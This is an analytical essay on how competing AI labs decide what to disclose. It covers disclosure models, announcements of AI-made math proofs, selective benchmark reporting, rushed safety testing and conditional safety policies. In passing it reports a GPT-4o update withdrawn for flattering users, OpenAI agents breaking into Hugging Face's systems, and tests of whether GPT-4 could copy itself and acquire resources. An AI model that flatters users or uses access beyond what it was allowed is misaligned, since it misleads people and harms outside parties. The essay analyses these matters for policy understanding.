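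The best lab may have the most to lose by publishing, since rivals learn more from it. Suppose a lab worth x to customers loses 0.6x by publishing and keeps 0.4x. If all labs are silent, customers value each at 50, and even the best lab, with an x of 100, would get only 40 by publishing, so all of them stay silent. But if all labs publish and customers assume that a silent lab is worth 0, every lab keeps publishing because it prefers 0.4x to nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no lab gains by changing course alone.

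Universal disclosure is more fragile than universal silence. Suppose the labs below 10 go silent for an unrelated reason, such as cautious lawyers. Customers then value a silent lab at 5, and a lab at 12 would keep only 4.8 by publishing, so it goes silent too. Each round raises the cut-off by a quarter, and after eleven rounds the whole industry is silent. Universal silence doesn't unravel in the same way, because even if the labs above 90 publish on principle, a lab at 89 still prefers silence. Only universal disclosure survives if publishing costs less than half of x.

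If disclosing a benchmark score puts a lab at a small, roughly fixed disadvantage, and disclosing a training method hurts the leader most, then the leading labs' turn to secrecy about methods looks like the collapse of a fragile equilibrium. But the leading labs would also have become secretive if disclosing methods had become more harmful to every lab.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that customers can check x. If they can't, the worst lab can claim that its x is 100, and sensible customers ignore everyone's claims. So a lab with a strong result has a reason to pay outside graders or to choose a kind of result anyone can verify.

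The model also assumes customers know that a silent lab has a score to hide. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. Suppose half the labs never ran the test, customers can't tell which half, and the untested labs would score 50 on average. Even if publishing is free, tested labs that score below about 41 stay silent, because customers judge a silent lab by the average of all silent labs, tested and untested, which is about 41. Dye's version describes AI better, because outsiders rarely know which tests a lab has run or which problems its model failed to solve.

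Microsoft's quick answer to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures fits the unravelling argument, which holds that labs with good results will disclose them, so people will take silence as a sign of poor results. But labs can also have legal reasons for silence. Anthropic was in a quiet period, when securities rules restrict what a company can say publicly, so we can't infer anything about its results from its silence.

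Finally, a real lab has hundreds of results, not just one as in the simple model, and it chooses when to publish each. The model therefore can't explain why a lab would announce a result early.

### When a half-finished result is worth announcing

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models how disclosure decisions unfold over time. Two firms work on a two-stage project without knowing whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can publish and collect a reward, p₁, but its rival can then start on stage two immediately and may win the second reward, p₂. If the firm keeps quiet, it works on stage two alone but risks the rival also solving stage one and taking half the credit. A firm that has found nothing grows steadily more pessimistic about stage one and eventually quits, because the research costs money.

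The model has a single symmetric equilibrium. Each firm publishes a success that comes before a time t₁, hides one that comes between t₁ and t₂, and quits at t₂ if it has solved nothing. Early on, the rival will keep working for a long time and may well succeed, so the firm publishes to get the credit first. Close to t₂, the rival is about to give up, and publishing would give it the solution.

In Song and Zhao's example the firms begin 80% confident that stage one is possible, and t₁ is 0.103 and t₂ is 0.294. (One unit of time is how long a firm takes on average to solve stage one if it is solvable.) When research costs a quarter as much, firms persist longer and the two times move to 1.346 and 1.537. But the hiding period lasts 0.19 in both cases, because its length doesn't depend on the cost of research:

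t₂ − t₁ = ln[H(p₁ + p₂) / (Hp₁ − μp₂)] / (H + μ)

H is the rate at which a firm solves stage one if it can be solved, and μ is the rate for stage two. The example sets H = 1, μ = 0.5, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.2. If the final product were worth as much as the first result (p₂ = 1), the formula would give a hiding period of 0.92, nearly five times as long as in the example. Once μp₂ reaches Hp₁, a firm never benefits from publishing early.

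So firms should announce results that are valuable in themselves and hide those that are mainly steps towards something bigger. A lab should announce a proof of a famous theorem, which brings prestige and gives rivals little they can sell, but hide a technique for making models better at AI research. This model of competition fits labs imperfectly, since they seldom quit the race and publishing a proof doesn't give rivals the system that found it. It also assumes that a firm learns about a rival's success only from a publication or a finished product, whereas in 2026 a lab could learn of it from a rumour.

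### Who checked the mathematics

Among AI results, mathematical proofs come closest to the verifiable information that the unravelling argument assumes. Many of the labs' proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

| Date | Announcement | Model | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI: 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad | Unreleased | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
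| 21 July 2025 | Google DeepMind: the same score | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | The Olympiad's own graders |
| About 1 August 2026 | OpenAI: ten results on open problems | GPT-6 Astra before its release | OpenAI, with Lean proofs; then outside experts, who disputed the novelty of two |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: a better bound on the zeros of the zeta function | Unreleased Claude | Two Anthropic mathematicians; Lean |
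| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | Unreleased, stronger than Astra | Lean; outside vetting incomplete |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | The same unreleased model | Lean for many of them |
| 20 November 2026 | An Anthropic mathematician: Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude | The Lean community, then individual mathematicians |

The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and both labs' models solved five of its six problems. Hassabis said DeepMind had waited because the organisers wanted experts to verify the results and the students to be recognised first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked. OpenAI posted its proofs so that others could check the grading. For two days it was the only lab to have announced a gold-medal score, though DeepMind's equal score had stronger certification.

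### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had resolved two of the seven. It had just begun training a much stronger model, and it set that model to work on all the open problems.

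About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved its computing power to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents found a flow whose speed grows without limit in finite time. They finished 88 hours after the effort began, and Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

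The rumour was wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who was collaborating with him privately. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They wanted to write it up readably, but after learning that word had reached OpenAI, they published late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop".

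So each side published sooner because of the other. This resembles the early phase of Song and Zhao's model, in which a firm claims credit because its rival may be close. But OpenAI had learned only that a solution might exist. Google and DeepMind learned something similar from GPT-3's results in 2020 and took months or years to act on it, whereas OpenAI's agents took four days. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wondered whether people might now spend millions of dollars to reach a solution first merely because they know an unpublished one exists. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions at all. If he is right, the race to announce brings some results out sooner but makes researchers more secretive about the work that leads to them.

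The source of the ideas is also disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but that method builds on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity doesn't show that anything leaked.

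Competition extended to credit. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The larger question in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) was whether scientists can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished discoveries.

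OpenAI said it made the release to inform the public about how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from the next models. It did not claim the prize. The announcement did inform the public, by revealing a model "significantly more capable" than Astra, which had begun to reach customers only five days earlier, but it was also excellent advertising. A lab that wanted either to inform the public or to advertise would have published, but only the race explains why OpenAI spent that week on these particular problems.

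In November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not yet fully vetted it. On 2 December, *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited the BBC as reporting that researchers trusted OpenAI's result less than the Riemann proof. Some of the scepticism concerned how much OpenAI owed to earlier work, which Lean can't determine.

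In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same model and warned that the ones without Lean proofs might contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted that mathematicians may need time to confirm them. A release this large gives a better idea of what a model can do than a few selected successes, but it leaves much of the checking to people OpenAI doesn't pay.

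### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website. He believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. He had used a version of Claude that isn't available to outsiders. Business Today, citing an Axios report, described such internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than the public ones.

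Lean passes a proof to a small program, the kernel, which accepts only steps that follow from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the famous one, so a person has to check that.

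Volunteers checked all this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
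- Several proof checkers, some by outside contributors, accepted the proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in it. Claude also helped Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic shorten the code. On 25 November they published two versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version a day later and found no errors.

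At the start of December, the proof was as certain as software could make it, but nobody fully understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page account of the ideas had gaps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete readable version and that the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement historic but expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

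Alpöge wrote that a full written proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, then explained three days later that the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his admission that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The joke was harmless, but newspapers had repeated the number as readily as the theorem, even though it was impossible to check.

Alpöge texted Amodei on a Sunday night but apparently waited to announce the result until Anthropic's shares had begun trading that Thursday, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic took no part in the announcement. Alpöge mentioned a constraint he had to respect, called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical reading of it. Under the unravelling argument, Anthropic should have published before investors set a price. The delay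 shows that other pressures can outweigh the wish to show off, though here they did so for only a few days.

### Successes without the failures

A correct proof can still give a false impression of the model that produced it, because it doesn't show how often the model failed on other problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from about 1 August, called its results a "selection", and the company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At $2,000 per attempt, a solution costs $2,000 if the model solved all ten problems it tried, but $200,000 if it solved ten out of a thousand.

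OpenAI had been more informative in February, when *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a challenge set by outside experts. Because others chose the problems, readers knew how many the model had attempted and could count the failures. Labs can make the same commitment in private research by publishing a list of problems before they start, but then they can't hide poor results.

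OpenAI also exaggerated how new the August results were. Its press release claimed the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results drew on recent papers without proper citation. Stephen Miller, whose 2016 argument appeared in one of the proofs, accused the company of effectively plagiarising him. Francesco Fournier-Facio, an expert on the other result, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper and blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI corrected the press release, promised small updates to the paper and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Lean had no bearing on this dispute, because a proof can be valid even if its main idea is ten years old.

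Anthropic was more restrained the same month. An unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a lower bound on a related question about the zeta function's zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the bound rose from 41.6% to 67.2% and that Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* also called the progress significant but said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Competition evidently doesn't force a lab to oversell, and modest claims may promote its work better when specialists will check them within days.

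Claims about laboratory science are harder to check than mathematical proofs. On 23 September Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said, in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the enzyme system may be just as real, but the discovery is much weaker evidence of what Claude can do without expert help. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs, and a tool of that kind couldn't have separated Claude's contribution from the scientists'.

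### Choosing the best score

Labs can report benchmark results selectively because they can take the same test many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh of Cohere and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site let some companies test models privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

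When a lab tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score, chance alone raises that score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each one's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer will, on average, land about 20 points above its true level. Real variants also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary engineering. The score is misleading if readers think it came from a single attempt, or if the lab releases a different variant.

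The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Chatbot Arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and had labelled this one as experimental, and it denied having trained its models on test questions. Those replies address the charge of cheating better than the charge of choosing a favourable version to submit. "The Leaderboard Illusion" later criticised this kind of selection. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and maintained that any developer could submit models. Cohere, whose researchers led the paper, competes with Meta and had an interest in the finding, but Meta never denied that it tests many variants.

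OpenAI's case is subtler because both scores were public. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, to compare AI models with people. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and helps decide how much of its earlier play the model can still see. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

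OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of its 99.9% score with OpenAI's own software. The company can fairly argue that customers also use its models with that software, so the score shows what the whole system can do. But anyone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the 62.7% score, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. Readers could find both scores because an outside body ran the test and published the less flattering result, whereas they learned of Meta's 27 variants only after a competitor investigated.

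## Release dates, safety testing and late reports

A rival's launch can also lead a lab to release a model earlier, with less testing. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, expects Heron to have 20 serious flaws. Each week of testing finds a quarter of those that remain, and each flaw that reaches customers costs Northgate $1 million in refunds and repairs. The first week of testing saves $5 million, the second $3.75 million and the sixth about $1.2 million. If a week's delay costs $1 million in lost sales, Northgate tests for six weeks and releases Heron with three or four flaws. Then a competitor launches a similar model and starts signing customers, which raises the cost of a week's delay to $3 million. Northgate now stops testing after two weeks and releases Heron with about eleven flaws.

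Northgate counts only its own losses, so if the flaws also harm people who aren't customers, even six weeks may be too short. The safety report is even easier to postpone. If it takes two weeks to write, delaying the launch for it costs $6 million, while publishing it after the launch costs almost nothing.

Strong rivals sometimes lead a lab to delay a release, because a lab whose new model would compare badly has a reason to keep working on it. This may have happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed deadlines. Google said in August 2026 that it was still testing the model, but three of its engineers blamed the delay on the company's failure to prioritise coding, where its rivals had pulled ahead, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

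### Three decisions before and after ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It used the model for safety research and didn't release it then because it didn't want to speed up progress across the field. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and was still testing it that autumn. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives worried a rival might release a chatbot first, so staff built ChatGPT around an older model in 13 days. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent a race to release the first popular chatbot, because OpenAI reacted to what it feared rivals might do.

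Google had announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from most of the public, partly because wrong or offensive answers could damage the company's reputation. After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. It announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns on, and that senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

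OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But Microsoft had put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before, so the public was using the model before OpenAI published anything about its risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. But the centre never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that more experiments were needed for a reliable judgement.

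All three companies acted roughly in line with how much they stood to lose by waiting. OpenAI could delay GPT-4 with little risk because ChatGPT was already the most popular product of its kind. Google waited while the main danger was embarrassment, then hurried once it might lose search customers. Anthropic's choice is the hardest to explain commercially, though it was a small company without a product, so it had fewer customers to lose and little computing power to serve them.

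### What the forecasters told OpenAI

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the launch would speed up the race between AI labs. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the possibility that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

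The forecasters predicted that several of these changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March rather than September, with a live-streamed demonstration and a list of corporate customers. It gave no reason for not delaying further, but it objected that quiet publicity may achieve little when people can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT supports this, since it drew wide attention despite launching as a "research preview".

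The exercise is rare evidence that a lab considered how its release would affect competitors, but it is hard to tell how much difference following the advice would have made. OpenAI published neither the indicators nor the size of the predicted effects, and it called its method experimental. The forecasters may have expected a six-month delay to have only a small effect. Rivals were making their own models available anyway. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google offered developers access to its PaLM model.

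OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 would affect international stability and concluded that it would mostly increase demand for competing products in other countries. A lab can therefore speed up a foreign rival without revealing any of its methods, because customers who see what its product does will want the same from the rival.

### Delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, compares what outsiders could learn about the labs from these releases. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper describes the GPT-4 system card as a signal that OpenAI took safety seriously, but one overshadowed by ChatGPT's success. It says that Anthropic, by delaying Claude, showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke, and it classes the delay as an instalment cost.

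A lab that delays a release loses revenue every month, but it may recover some of it later. CSET puts costs that a sender pays at the start and can offset later in a separate category, reducible costs. If customers and recruits chose Anthropic for its reputation for caution, the cost of its delay belongs at least partly in that category.

The bigger problem is that almost nobody outside Anthropic saw the signal while it could still have reassured anyone. To reassure OpenAI in 2022, Anthropic would have had to announce that it had a strong chatbot and wasn't going to release it. Disclosing that capability might have pushed others to build their own. A lab that keeps a model secret to avoid starting a race can get credit for its restraint only afterwards, and rivals then have to trust the lab's account of why it waited.

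OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the paper, which compared the company's safety record unfavorably with a competitor's. The New York Times reported that he told colleagues it was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying publicly that he hadn't been consistently candid with it, so the paper was at most one of several causes. Toner left the board when he returned a few days later. She has since alleged that he misled other directors to try to remove her over the paper.

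### Products that arrive before their reports

In 2023, the main labs promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. They didn't always publish the report by the time customers could use the model.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | Mid-April 2025, with a fuller version later that month | Six pages at first; results on dangerous capabilities in the fuller version |
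| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Some test results on a general safety page in May |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Long system card, including tests for deception and help with weapons |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Short model card on dangerous knowledge, refusals and dishonesty |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | System card; OpenAI treated the model as high-risk in biology |
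| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | System card at launch; a further report on 10 February | The later report covered the risk of sabotage by the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Preliminary finding in early August | OpenAI couldn't rule out its highest level of cyber risk |

Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, it made the "experimental" model free to everyone who used the Gemini app. Transformer reports one defence of the delay, which is that Google's promise to the White House didn't specifically require a report on launch day. But for weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous abilities.

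OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, came out the next day and makes a similar distinction. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly. The distinction makes sense if a stronger model is already on sale with a full report. The weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as frontier, and an internal committee settles the unclear cases.

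xAI explained least. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results for six weeks. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly in the meantime. Competition can help here, because a lab that has paid for testing and written a report has every reason to point out that a rival hasn't.

Anthropic had promised the additional sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and it didn't want to rely only on subjective judgements about this. It has since separated its main risk reports from its launches. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already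 analysed. It wanted to avoid rewriting a thorough report at short notice. Similarly, in 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. Taking longer can therefore improve a report, though a lab in a hurry to launch would make the same argument.

With Astra, OpenAI reversed the usual order of release and disclosure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's preliminary finding about the model's cyber capabilities weeks before the launch, along with its plan to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model first. This gave outsiders the early notice that critics of late reports had wanted, and it also let customers know that a very capable model was on its way.

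Competition alone doesn't explain this record. OpenAI faced much the same rivals when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and GPT-5 with one, and Anthropic published on launch day in the same market as xAI. A company with rivals loses more by delaying a launch to finish a report, but it can avoid the delay by starting the report earlier. Whether it does probably depends more on its staff and its promises than on competition. A prompt report isn't necessarily informative, either. Transformer quotes an analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its tests of biological risk for o1-preview, an earlier model, but still couldn't tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

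### Days instead of months

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed the main safety tests into a week and sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's system card in August.

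In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed the change on pressure to keep up with rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework followed soon after these reports.

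Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had made its tests more efficient by automating them, and it gave the faster pace of releases as a reason for relying on automation. Under the framework, every covered model goes through automated evaluations with thresholds that OpenAI sets beforehand. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

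Fewer days don't always mean less testing, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they are most likely to miss abilities like those in the tester's example, which took two months to find. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, also wrote that it had relatively little time.

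More time for testing wouldn't have prevented every mistake, since it doesn't help much if a company overrules the people who notice a problem. Later in April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and had to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it. Transformer cites this as a failure of OpenAI's testing that outside experts might have caught. But OpenAI said that some of its own expert testers had felt something was off, and that it launched the update anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good.

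### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, the company would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. By 2025, OpenAI's policy also described when it might relax its own safety requirements because a rival was being careless.

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 considers what happens if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, then in that area of capability "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if three conditions hold:

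- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support this claim.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

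OpenAI is replacing this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* added that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

Anthropic changed its policy more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable, whatever other labs did. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In version 3.4, effective since 8 July, Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them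 unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a rival introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do as well, but it won't necessarily delay.

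Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is strongest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report comparing its capabilities and safeguards with theirs, and both its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

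Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose Northgate and two other labs have equal numbers of users, and each Northgate user creates one unit of risk while each user of the other labs creates two. If Northgate withdraws and its users move to the other labs, total risk rises by 20%. Northgate also loses the money that funds its safety research. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

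The arithmetic assumes that Northgate's pause has no effect on the other labs, but OpenAI's forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 would reduce acceleration. When a leading lab pauses, its rivals have less to chase and copy. Its safety policy may also influence them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, when it still promised to pause on its own. The argument from arithmetic is stronger for a lab in the middle of the pack, whose pause would hardly affect the others, and weakest for the leader. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead is consistent with this.

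The main objection is that labs can cite each other to justify weakening their safeguards. Suppose a second lab has a rule like OpenAI's, and a third releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. OpenAI and the second lab could then each weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the third's. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and every lab can claim that its own small change makes no difference. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from the same period, concluded that the document as a whole wasn't much of a commitment.

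When a lab changes a policy under pressure, its later promises also become less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others may have relied on. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, wasn't at the company when it made those commitments and thinks the mistake was making such specific ones. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Transformer in 2025 that companies would probably end up breaking their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy openly, which is more honest than quietly breaking it but leaves outsiders with a weaker promise.

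Both companies' clauses also depend on information that competition makes scarce. Anthropic can't have clear evidence that no rival will soon match its model if rivals keep their best models internal, and OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a competitor lacks safeguards if the competitor hasn't published a report. This makes Anthropic's promise to delay less likely to apply, but OpenAI's permission to relax harder to use. As of July 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

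Labs can still slow down without waiting for rivals. In August OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that new safety requirements were slowing the company's releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI introduced those requirements after its own agents had attacked another company, when it had become clear how damaging releasing a model too early could be.

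## Keeping capable models internal or restricted

A lab that doesn't release a model can still use it. Frontier labs normally test and improve their newest models in-house for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During that time the model may also write code and run experiments for the lab, so a delay before release can benefit the lab even if nothing is wrong with the model.

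### What the lag is worth

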